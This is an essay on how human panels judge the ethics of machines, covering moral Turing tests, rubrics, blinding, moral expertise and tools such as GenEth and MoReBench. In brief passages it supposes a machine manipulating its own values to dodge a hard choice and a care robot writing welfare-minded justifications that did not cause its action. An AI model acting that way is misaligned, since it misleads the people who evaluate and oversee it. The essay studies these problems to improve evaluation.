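# Who Should Judge the Ethics of Machines: Panels, Disagreement and What Their Scores Show

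## Why machine ethics is scored by panels

Machine ethics is the study and building of machines that must themselves behave ethically. It is distinct from the ethics of the people who make, sell or use them. The field covers home robots, cars, weapons, medical advisers and, more recently, language models. Builders want to know how ethically their machines behave, but for most hard cases there is no list of correct answers to check against. One way to find out is to ask a panel of people to rate what the machine did and turn their ratings into a score.

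Suppose a teenager who is too young to drink asks her family's household robot to fetch her a beer while her mother is out. *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* describes a similar case from a 2021 competition for robot designers. An engineer can write a test script for most of what the robot does next, such as finding the fridge, gripping the can and avoiding the dog. Each check has an expected result, which software compares with what happened.

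The obvious ethical result to expect is that the robot refuses to bring the girl beer. One team in the competition gave its robot almost exactly that rule, allowing no alcohol while the mother is away. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), the judges then asked what should happen if the mother had bought the robot jointly with a long-term girlfriend, or if the mother was at home but drunk and made a bad decision. How the robot refuses also matters. It might refuse quietly, or refuse and then report the girl to her mother, but a script that checks only whether beer was delivered would give both the same mark.

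Engineers can handle what-ifs for a while by adding a line to the test script for each one, but somebody has to decide what each line should require, and nobody has a list of the circumstances that matter. In another poll on care robots, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor had told her to quit, asked for a drink. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports that respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot, which few engineers would have thought to include in a test script.

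Some responses are better than others, but finding out which takes judgement. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that a robot that brought the girl a beer and the car keys had acted badly. One competition judge's conclusion that "there's no right answer" therefore seems too strong.

A judge is a person who applies that judgement to a machine's behaviour or reasoning, and a panel is all the judges whose ratings go into one evaluation. The judges rate cases. A case is one situation together with what the machine did or answered in it, so the same request with the mother at home would be a different case. Each judge measures the behaviour against a standard, which may be personal conviction, a named ethical theory, a set of rules or the norms of a community. Two judges can give the robot the same low mark on different standards, one because it overrode the girl's wishes and the other because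 it broke a house rule about telling tales.

A panel's score is reliable to the extent that repeating the evaluation with other judges of the same kind would give the same scores. It is valid to the extent that it measures what its users take it to measure, which here is ethical quality. A panel of strict teetotallers might be very reliable about the beer, since any other group of teetotallers would give much the same marks, but its score might mostly measure disapproval of alcohol. A panel can also end up rating something easier, such as whether the robot was safe or polite. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) hold that product safety is not enough and that a machine's behaviour also has to satisfy appropriate norms.

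### Proofs, laws and labelled data

Panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. It is reasonable to ask whether something firmer could take their place.

Mathematical proof looks like the firmest way to judge a machine's ethics. A model checker is a program that searches the possible states of a mathematical model, here of a machine and its surroundings, for one that breaks a stated property. Researchers have used one on the planning software of an unmanned aircraft. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues explain how this kind of software chooses in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017). Its designers give it a complete ranking of abstract principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". A person or system outside the software then marks which principles each available action would breach. The software picks the least unethical action under the ranking, and the model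 checker confirms that it always does.

Such a proof would be useful for the home robot because it covers every situation in the model, and no panel can look at every situation. But the proof still depends on human judgement, because people choose the principles, put them in order and mark which actions breach them. If nobody marks "tell the mother about the request" as a breach of the girl's privacy, the proof succeeds even though the robot tells the mother. Verification can also be too slow. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports that the aircraft's developers needed four days to verify four properties, and that model checkers could not keep up in real time with a changing context.

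Where the law sets limits, a tester can use them. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, mention the laws of war and the engineers' code of ethics as suitable for their own domains. They also point out that the law does not cover most of everyday morality. Lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged at a household machine that deceived them all day. Even where a law applies, someone has to decide what it requires in each case. The laws of war, for example, require an attacker to keep harm in proportion to the military objective, and Nallur doubts that any known "ethical governor", a module that blocks forbidden actions before the machine carries them out, could work out whether a given response is proportionate.

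Of the alternatives, a labelled dataset takes the fewest resources to run. Each case in it comes with a right answer, and the machine's score is the share of cases it gets right. In one system that Charisi and colleagues describe, each case compares two actions, and a label records which is more ethical. Each action also has a whole number for every morally relevant feature, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. Refusing the beer might get +2 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting the girl's autonomy. Someone has to judge what each number and label should be. The system's builders, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, addressed who should make such judgements in *Machine Ethics* (2007), writing that ethics "requires much study and experience".

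A labelled dataset is therefore a record of a panel's past judgments. Researchers can reuse the labels without paying the annotators again, but a label that six annotators out of ten chose looks the same as one that all ten chose, unless the dataset's makers published the split.

### How builders had tested their machines by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched the literature for machines with ethics built into them and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. More than half of the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between papers that used proofs and papers that tested the machine by comparing its output with some accepted answer. In the survey's paper-by-paper listing, tests against the opinion of experts or lay people outnumber tests against laws by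 about three to one. Builders who ran tests therefore relied mostly on people's moral opinions, though they often didn't treat the choice of people as a serious design question.

The survey finds problems with each source of answers. Lay opinion varies between cultures and is evenly split within some countries on questions such as abortion. Even widely shared opinions can be wrong, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Experts in ethics are deeply divided on some fundamental questions, and other researchers dispute whether they have any special expertise.

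Tolmeijer and colleagues then warn against overstating this. Dilemmas like the trolley problem are rare, and in many ordinary domains lay people and experts largely agree on how to behave decently. Someone who builds a machine only for mundane tasks may never meet a true dilemma. I think this is right as far as it goes, but we can only learn that people agree about a task by asking them, and the judges in the competition still disagreed about many things when the task was as mundane as fetching a drink.

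For the survey, two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the machines by the type of ethical theory each one followed. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four papers, even though deciding whether a machine follows rules or weighs consequences should be easier than deciding whether it behaved well.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no benchmarks, meaning shared sets of tasks on which builders could compare their machines. Philosophical dilemmas had filled the gap. Nallur lists four that builders commonly used:

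- In the trolley problem, a driver must steer a runaway trolley onto a track with five workers or a track with one.
- In the burning room, a robot must decide whether to risk its own destruction to save an object, without knowing how much its owner values the object.
- In the lying dilemma, a care robot could use a lie and some guilt to get its patient to exercise.
- In "cake or death", a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill them.

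Nallur attributes the popularity of dilemmas mostly to engineering culture. He says engineers feel a need for benchmarks, dilemmas seem to offer a "neutral" and "objective" one whatever the machine's design or theory, and nobody had proposed a better objective test. He concedes that the set of dilemmas may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it and may illustrate only one kind of decision problem.

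A more basic difficulty is that a dilemma doesn't come with an answer. A builder who counts a run as a success because the machine steered towards the one worker has already decided that this is the right way to steer. "Cake or death" is the exception, because everyone knows the answer; it tests whether a machine can manipulate its own values to avoid a hard choice. For the other three dilemmas, the builder is the only judge. Only three of the ten implementations in Nallur's comparison had a user study.

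### The moral Turing test

Another proposal, the moral Turing test, is meant to avoid the argument about standards. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser, in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), suggested restricting the conversation to morality. The machine passes if interrogators cannot identify it more often than chance.

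What counts as "more often than chance" depends heavily on the number of trials. In a hundred trials, guessing gives about fifty correct identifications, and an interrogator needs 59 to beat chance at the usual five per cent significance level. In ten trials, the interrogator needs nine. A machine can therefore pass a short test easily, and passing one is weak evidence that it resembles a person.

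Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that a conversational test rewards what a machine says, so they considered a version based on what it does. The interrogator reads paired descriptions of morally significant actions, with every identifying reference removed. In each pair, a human performed one action and a machine performed the other. The machine fails if the interrogator can identify it. The flaw in this version is that a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to identify and would therefore fail.

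To fix this, they proposed the comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one of the two agents acted less morally than the other, instead of guessing who did what. The machine passes if judges do not rate it less moral than the other agent.

This repairs the flaw, but the judges now bring in the disagreement about standards that the test was supposed to bypass. Suppose one description has the agent refuse the beer and say nothing more, and the other has the agent refuse and telephone the mother. A judge who cares about discretion will mark down the phone call, while one who cares about parental authority will mark down the silence.

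A win shows only that judges thought the machine no worse than a particular set of humans, not that it was right, since both may have acted badly. A machine built in a slave-owning society, for example, could have matched the people around it by defending slavery. The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) compared answers from the language model GPT-4 with answers from university undergraduates. A published reply is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. If the reply is right, judges in such a test may be rewarding good prose.

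Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to basing the test on imitation, which leaves it open to deception and poor reasoning. They would rather verify a transparent system that represents its norms explicitly. That would catch a machine that merely talks well, though someone would still have to choose the norms. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* also distinguishes talk from conduct, noting that an agent can know which action the reasons support without being disposed to take it, and vice versa. The test still has defenders, including Bohn, who argues for it in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further reply to criticism in 2025.

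### Three jobs for a panel

Judges in the comparative test have to decide what counts as moral and apply that standard at the same time. An evaluator can give those two tasks to different people.

A panel can write the standard by deciding, before anyone rates the machine, what good behaviour would involve. Its members may record this in a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. In the beer example, they might require a refusal, forbid a lecture and say when the mother should be told. The choice of members matters a great deal because later judges can hardly make up for what the panel leaves out. Charisi and colleagues name designers, users and regulators as groups that each need assurance about a machine's ethics, and a list written by designers alone may omit what a regulator most wants to know.

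Judging behaviour against a standard is a different task, which requires reading the case carefully and applying the criteria consistently. A judge can do this well while privately disagreeing with the criteria. If the same few people wrote the rubric and applied it, their high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they may share an understanding they never wrote down.

The panel's remaining job is to check an automated scorer, an AI model that rates responses in place of human judges. The panel rates a sample of the responses the scorer has rated, and the evaluator compares the two sets of ratings. Close agreement is evidence that the scorer reproduces this panel's ratings on similar responses, but not that the panel's ratings are right.

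Published descriptions often don't distinguish between writing the criteria and rating the machine. "Ethicists evaluated the robot" could mean that two ethicists drafted the criteria and students did all the rating, in which case the ethicists' expertise supports the criteria but not the scores.

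## What the judges are asked

The phrase "ethicists evaluated the robot" also leaves out what question the ethicists answered. One action can score very high on one question about its ethics and very low on another. Tests of language models have the same problem. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University, notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

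Suppose that Martin, who is 79, lives with a care robot that hands him a blood-pressure tablet every morning. One Tuesday he leaves the tablet on the table. The robot reminds him at nine and again at ten. At eleven it messages his daughter Ruth, who arranges his care, to say that he has missed a dose. An evaluator could ask a panel any of these questions about the message:

- Was it permissible?
- Was it the best option the robot had?
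- Did it follow the robot's rules?
- Were the robot's reasons good?
- Would you prefer it to another response, such as a third reminder?

Asking whether an action is permissible sets a low bar. If all the judges say yes, they have found nothing seriously wrong with telling Ruth, but they might also approve of a robot that kept reminding Martin and told nobody. The question therefore helps decide whether a machine is fit to release, but it is much less useful for ranking machines that are.

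Judges have to know what else the robot could have done to say whether the message was the best option. It could have asked Martin why he left the tablet, since he may have stopped taking it because it makes him dizzy. It could also have called the nurse or waited until the evening. A high score means the judges could think of nothing better, and judges who hear only about "tell Ruth" and "do nothing" will think of few alternatives. Judges also need medical facts, such as whether missing a single dose of this drug does any harm.

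The question about rules is nearly factual. If the robot's manual requires a report within two hours of a missed dose, a judge can check the times in the log. Judges should agree almost completely, and if they don't, the manual is probably unclear. A high score means the robot did what its makers told it to. A robot could score just as high by following a manual that required it to report Martin's visitors to Ruth.

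To answer the question about reasons, judges need some account of why the robot acted. "A missed dose could harm him, and he agreed in March that Ruth should know" is a better reason than "families who receive alerts renew their subscriptions", though Ruth gets the same message either way. A high score means that the reasons the judges saw support the action, but the action may still be a mistake, for example if Martin had already taken a tablet from another box.

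A preference score is a win rate, so it depends on which other responses the judges compare. The message to Ruth would easily beat calling an ambulance, but it might lose to first asking Martin what was wrong. Judges may also prefer a response because it is shorter or kinder in tone.

All ten judges on a panel might agree that the message was permissible and followed the rules, while six approve of the reasons and only two think it was the best option. The maker could then advertise an ethics score of 100% while a critic quotes 20%, and both would be reporting the panel's answers correctly.

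Smaller changes of wording matter too. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked people about an agent who could sacrifice one person to benefit many. When the agent was human, participants generally thought the sacrifice permissible, but they blamed a person who made it more than one who did nothing. An evaluator who asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible would have missed this difference in blame.

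The evaluator should choose the question before recruiting judges, because the question determines who can answer it. Judges who check the log against the manual must be able to read both, but a choice between two robots should go to people who might have to live with one.

### Choosing the standard

"Was it permissible?" is still incomplete, because judges can measure the message against different standards. The simplest instruction is for judges to use their own convictions. The score then shows how many of these particular judges approve, but not why the others object. A line of written explanation with each rating would show their reasons.

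An evaluator can instead assign the judges an ethical theory. A consequentialist judge compares the likely outcomes of telling Ruth and not telling her. A deontological judge considers duties, and so asks whether Martin consented and whether the robot had promised to keep his secrets. The score measures how well the behaviour fits the theory, so only a reader who accepts the theory can treat it as a measure of ethical quality.

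Philosophy Bench uses ethical theories to describe language models, not to grade them. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* (2026) reports that the benchmark gives models 100 everyday dilemmas, and three AI models vote on whether each response leans towards duty or towards outcomes. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most when its instructions told it to reason in one of the two ways. An evaluator who wants a panel to rate a model therefore also has to record the model's instructions, because the ratings may otherwise reflect those instructions rather than the model.

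The third kind of standard is the norms of a community. The judge reports what people in Martin's town, or in his family's culture, would accept from a care robot, even if the judge disagrees. In some families a daughter would be hurt if she weren't told about the missed dose, while in others telling her would humiliate her father. A judge who doesn't know the community can only guess. A high score also indicates acceptance only by that community, which limits where the maker can use the score.

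If the instructions don't specify whether judges should give their own view or their community's, each judge will choose. Suppose five of ten judges give their own view and two of them approve, while the other five report what their neighbours think and all approve. The panel's approval rate is 70%, which measures neither the judges' own views nor local norms.

### What the judges see

Most judges read a short text by someone else, who has already made some of the moral decisions. "The robot informed his carer" and "the robot reported him to his daughter" describe the same message. Mentioning Martin's dizziness in a summary signals to the judge that it matters, while omitting it removes the best argument against the robot.

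Video shows how the robot spoke to Martin and how he reacted. It also shows what the robot looks like, which may influence judges who are meant to rate its decision. A log gives the exact times and messages, but judges need training to read one, and it may not record Martin's expression when he refused. For the questions about permissibility and the best option, a reasonable compromise is to give judges a plain written account and make the log available to any who want to check it.

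The machine's own explanation needs more care, because a good explanation can make a poor decision look better. The evaluator can have judges rate the action before and after they read the explanation. The difference between the two ratings is the effect of the explanation, which the evaluator can't measure if judges see everything at once.

### Rating scales and paired comparisons

On a rating scale, a judge gives each response a number, say from 1 for "very unethical" to 7 for "very ethical". Scales are quick, and they can show that every response was bad. Their main weakness is that judges use the numbers differently, so a severe judge's 4 may express the same opinion as a generous judge's 6. If the scale is vague, judges may also answer different questions, with one giving a 7 to anything permissible and another keeping it for the best possible response. Describing each number, for instance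 4 as "acceptable, but the robot had a clearly better option", helps with both problems.

In a paired comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same situation and picks the better one. Severity matters much less here, because a severe judge and a generous judge can pick the same winner. But, as in the comparative moral Turing test, the winner may still be bad. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Ten responses need ten ratings on a scale but form 45 pairs. A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case their choices don't give a ranking.

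A study can combine pairs with ratings. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated human and GPT-4 answers shown side by side. The study used ten such pairs, according to *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. The study did not compare this format with separate ratings, so it doesn't show which is better. A sensible default is to use pairs to choose between two versions of a machine, and a rating scale with described points to decide whether either is good enough.

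### Blinding

Blinding means withholding from judges any information that should not affect their ratings, such as the name of the company and the version of the machine. Judges should also not see one another's ratings before giving their own. When the panel is checking an automated scorer, judges should not see its marks either, because some of the agreement between the two would then come from copying.

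It is harder to hide whether a person or a machine produced the response. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to tell the difference. According to a 2024 preprint of the study, they collected judgements on 60 scenarios from people and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They then showed these judgements to 230 new participants, who guessed the source of each one and said whether they agreed with it and with its justification.

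Participants identified the source more often than chance. The preprint reports rates of 64% and 71%, and a rate below 60% when the researchers had "humanized" the machine's text. If participants guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell, a rate of 71% would mean that they recognised the source of 42% of the answers and guessed another 29% correctly. So leaving off the label only partly blinds a panel. The exact figures may not apply to current models, since GPT-3.5 was already several generations old when the paper came out.

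People did not prefer human answers overall, and they favoured the machine's justifications in particularly hard moral scenarios. But they were less likely to agree with a judgement when they believed a machine had made it, whether or not one had. Judges who suspect that answers came from a machine could therefore mark down people's answers as well as the machine's.

This association does not by itself show that the belief lowered agreement, because someone who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues found that length, typing errors, first-person pronouns and cost-benefit vocabulary influenced both participants' guesses about who wrote an answer and their agreement with it. Participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, possibly because they expected it from an AI. To isolate the effect of the label, an evaluator can split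 the panel at random, show both halves the same answer, and tell one half that a person wrote it and the other that a machine did.

An evaluator can easily remove some of the cues by correcting the spelling and cutting the answers to a similar length, without changing what they recommend. Cost-benefit language is harder to remove because it can be part of the reasoning the judges are supposed to rate. If the care robot told Ruth because it had compared the risk of a stroke with the loss of privacy, an editor who cut that comparison to hide that the answer came from a machine would also cut the robot's reasons.

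Asking about the source last, as *Attributions toward Artificial Agents* did, also helps keep judges from trying to spot the machine while they rate. The evaluator can then compare ratings from judges who guessed "machine" with ratings from those who guessed "person". A large gap may mean the blinding failed.

Judges should sometimes know whether they are judging a human or a machine. In two online experiments by Malle and colleagues, with 316 participants in total, people more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. They also blamed a robot that refused more than a human who did. If people hold robots to different norms, a judge who doesn't know that the agent is a robot may apply the wrong ones.

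The difference does not always appear. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies with a national security dilemma and found that people seemed to apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans, though they still assigned them different amounts of blame. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that answers about blame depend most on whether a person or a machine acted, and that a panel comparing the two would do better to ask what the agent should have done.

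For Martin's robot, the evaluator has to decide whether the fact that it is a robot is part of the case. It probably is, because a neighbour who mentions the missed tablet to Ruth noticed it by chance, while the robot watches Martin all day. Judges should know that, but they don't need to know which company built the robot.

### From verdicts to reasoning

Four of the five questions about Martin's robot ask for an opinion of what it did, and only one asks about its reasons. Published tests of language models focus even more on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models, and all but one tested the models' verdicts on cases. Three-quarters compared the answers with some reference standard. Only 39% assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, and nearly all of those used human judges to do it.

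Snoswell and colleagues think this is a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems and there is usually no correct verdict to match. They would ask a machine to be reasonable, as people in a plural society ask of one another. On their account, a reasonable agent keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

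They also object that, with one possible exception, every paper in the survey gave the model a tidy scenario in which the researcher had already picked out what mattered. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A real care robot would have to notice, in hours of sound and video, the one time Martin says, while looking for his glasses, that the new tablets make him dizzy.

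In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored models on whether they identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, connected them to reasons, reached a coherent judgement and recognised what information was missing. When the researchers buried the relevant features in irrelevant detail, several models did worse than ordinary people.

Haas and colleagues (2026) make a related case in *Nature* for testing "moral competence". UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, explains that a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a stronger sense of "competence" would also require motivation, responsibility and concern for others, which current models lack. Counting good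 answers cannot show a panel whether a model is competent in either sense.

One obstacle is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. A model trained on most of the internet may repeat a familiar argument without reasoning about the case, so evaluators need cases it has not seen. Another is that small changes in format can reverse a model's answer, as happened in one study they cite when identical questions were switched from multiple choice to brief open-ended answers. They propose running each scenario many times with some details changed, to check that the model changes its answer when a morally relevant detail changes and keeps it when an irrelevant one does. The last obstacle is that morality varies between cultures. They don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that culturally specific evaluations may be needed.

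To judge Martin's robot in this way, a panel would need a record of the whole morning, including the parts where nothing happened, and the robot's reasoning, as well as a description of the message to Ruth. It would also need variants of the case. In one, the missed dose might fall on a Wednesday, which should make no difference. In another, Martin might have told the robot never to discuss his health with Ruth, which should matter a great deal. Rating eight variants on the five dimensions that Kilov and colleagues used would require 40 ratings from each judge, compared with one for a simple verdict.

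Even then, judges would see only the reasons the machine gave. None of the 69 papers checked whether a model's justification actually produced its verdict. A robot could send every message because of a two-hour timer, then add a thoughtful paragraph about Martin's welfare.

Machines affect people through their behaviour. Martin loses the same privacy whether the robot told Ruth out of something like concern or because of a timer. If it behaves well for years, he has little reason to care how well it reasons about ethics. Rating the reasoning may also penalise machines that behave well. The Decoder reports that in Philosophy Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made fewer outright mistakes than any other family, yet they mostly avoided moral language and showed little ethical reflection of their own.

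The best answer to this is that no panel can watch a machine for years before its release. It sees a few dozen cases and has to predict the rest. A robot that reports missed doses for good reasons should cope better when Martin's circumstances change. Haas and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. But Snoswell and colleagues, who also want to test reasoning, write that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them. If that is right, a high score for reasoning is weak evidence about behaviour until somebody shows that the stated reasons drive the actions.

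Varying the cases partly solves this problem, because it lets judges learn something about a machine's reasons from its behaviour alone. If the robot messages Ruth in exactly the same way after Martin has forbidden it, the robot evidently gives his wishes no weight, even if it writes well about autonomy. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea, testing whether a model picks out the same features as morally relevant when only irrelevant details change. But a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so a panel still has to decide which details should matter.

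## Philosophers and ethicists as judges

Moral philosophers are an obvious choice for a panel because they spend much of their working lives deciding which details of a case should matter. But philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can be an expert on ethics in the way a radiologist is an expert on reading scans, since a patient can often find out later whether the radiologist was right.

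### The argument over moral expertise

When Peter Singer arrived at Oxford as a graduate student in 1969, most leading moral philosophers thought it was a mistake to look to their subject for guidance. Singer (2024) recalls C. D. Broad's view that telling people what they ought to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job. Singer challenged that view in a three-page article, *Moral experts* (1972).

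Singer argues in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. He reasons that moral decisions are difficult because people have to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and watch for their own biases, such as a wish to go on eating meat.

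Singer's argument is a good reason to put a philosopher on the panel that judges Martin's care robot. She would probably ask at once whether his agreement in March that Ruth should know about missed doses still held after he began to feel dizzy. But only part of the argument is about philosophers. An evaluator can pay any judge to spend more time, and a pharmacist knows more than a philosopher about the effect of one missed tablet.

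Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, considers four common objections to moral expertise:

- Moral philosophers disagree deeply with one another.
- Nobody has a clear way to identify the experts.
- Morality is not objective enough for anyone to be an expert on it.
- Ordinary people do not follow moral experts' advice.

He rejects all four as reasons to deny that philosophers have moral expertise. The first two are still practical problems for an evaluator. Checking an ethicist's record takes another moral judgement, whereas anyone can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather. Evaluators rely instead on degrees and publications, which show mainly that other philosophers respect the person. If six of ten ethicists approve of the message to Ruth and four object, at least four are wrong, assuming there is a right answer, and the evaluator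 can't tell which side is wrong.

Archard has a different reason for doubt. He argues that modern moral philosophers treat even a developed theory as anchored in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people know and live by. A philosopher testing a theory of privacy will ask whether it gives sensible answers about people like Martin, but Martin's neighbours can recognise a sensible answer too.

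In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute this argument. One objection to the argument is that knowing the precepts is different from applying them well. Most adults know the rules of arithmetic, but accountants make fewer mistakes with them. The comparison gives philosophers only limited support, because moral judgments are harder to check than an accountant's sums, which anyone can verify with a calculator.

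Evaluators can handle much of the dispute more easily if they separate skill in moral reasoning from authority over the verdict. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "content expertise" for superior knowledge of what is moral, and argues against two recent accounts of why people might give others authority on that basis. Claiming that philosophers are skilled at moral reasoning is more modest. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, thinks they can help people make better-informed choices while leaving them free to disagree about how to weigh the costs and benefits.

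Most philosophers believe in moral expertise, according to the discussion section of a survey, reposted on the website Ethical Psychology. Only a small minority held that philosophers have no advantage in either moral analysis or moral judgement. Philosophers have a stake in the answer, so the survey is weak evidence that they are right.

An evaluator who asks philosophers to write criteria, or to find gaps in a machine's argument, relies mostly on their skill. Using their verdicts as the answer key relies on their authority, so the evaluator needs to explain why other people should accept it. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise, since only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements, but he argues on grounds of autonomy and democracy that they should not want others to defer to them. A maker that prints "approved by ethicists" on the robot's box invites Martin's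 family to defer to the ethicists.

Even skill in reasoning may not transfer well to a particular setting. *Against ethical experts* (2021), an article on BMJ's medical ethics blog, warns that applying moral theories in a clinic can introduce "philosophical non-problems" and obscure what a clinician has learned from knowing the patient. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it fully. If this account is right, a CV is a poor guide to who has that expertise.

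### Whether training steadies judgement

If philosophical training improves moral judgement, it should at least protect philosophers from influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) call professional philosophers a "best case" for the skilled use of principles in moral judgement, and note that several have claimed their training protects them from unwanted bias.

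Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people the same moral scenarios in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which suggests that some of them were choosing principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

Singer argues that time matters as well as training. In a 2015 follow-up, the same two researchers made some participants stop and consider other ways of describing the case. Order and wording still affected philosophers as much as they affected other academics, and the delay did not reduce these effects.

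These were short, artificial puzzles, and a philosopher who judges them inconsistently might still notice more than other people in a long, messy case. But philosophers need cases in random order and neutral wording as much as anyone else does, and an evaluator can easily provide both.

Philosophers also have no shared ethical theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, all had substantial support, but none had a majority. Yet a clear majority would turn the trolley towards the one worker in the standard case. People who disagree about theories can agree about a case, and a builder can try to use that agreement.

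### GenEth's test with five ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases. The cases have the same form as those in the Andersons' labelled data. For each duty, the program subtracts one action's number from the other's, then searches for a rule that fits the verdicts.

One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Taking control is therefore 2 points better on staying in lane and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the ethicists judged that the car should take control. In the second case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control would improve no score and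 be 2 points worse on autonomy, so they judged that the car should leave the driver alone.

GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer ranks the wrong action higher in any case. If this also excludes a right action, the program adds an alternative clause to allow it. After the two driving cases, the principle ranks an action higher if it is at least 1 better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on either the lane or autonomy. After six cases, the principle has five clauses.

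The method makes ethicists explain their verdicts. If they enter two cases with identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and they then have to name a feature they left out, use a finer scale or change a verdict. This process uses their skill in reasoning, and even a builder who doesn't trust their verdicts could find it useful.

Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test to evaluate the principles. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They chose the better action in each dilemma and, unlike Turing's interrogator, did not have to guess who was answering. Their choices matched the program's on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

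One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21. Without the project's ethicist, the rate falls slightly, to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

Counting the project's own ethicist as a judge makes a bigger difference to another result. Anderson and Anderson report that most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, with all five agreeing on 17 questions and a majority on the other 11. Those 11 questions drew 17 dissenting answers, no more than two each, so six of them must have had two dissenters. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split two against two on those six questions, and the program had a majority only because an ethicist who had worked on it was counted.

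About 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned. The program fits those cases by design, so its answer to each is the verdict the ethicists had already given. These questions therefore test whether new ethicists agree with the earlier ones, which is useful to know but provides little evidence about the program. The remaining questions, about 11 of the 28, test whether the principle extends to new cases.

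The most contested of the four domains was reconsidering treatment, where a health worker must either accept a patient's refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive domain, and in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) they say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists lack a consensus. Martin's robot would soon run into this problem, because reminding him again when he leaves his tablet on the table may amount to asking him to reconsider his treatment.

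The Andersons expected higher agreement if they reworded the questions to point more directly at the ethically relevant features. That would probably work, but partly because the wording would tell the judges what to look at. The test also doesn't cover how a robot gets its inputs. The Andersons' prototype is a small robot that issues medication reminders, and a human overseer enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. If the overseer enters "considerable" harm when "none" is correct, the robot could follow a principle that every ethicist accepts and still give Martin needless reminders all day.

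### MoReBench's experts and their rubrics

Philosophers can also write the scoring criteria and leave the scoring to someone else. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 scenarios. In about 59% of the scenarios, an AI advises a person, for example on whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, the AI has to decide for itself what to do, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

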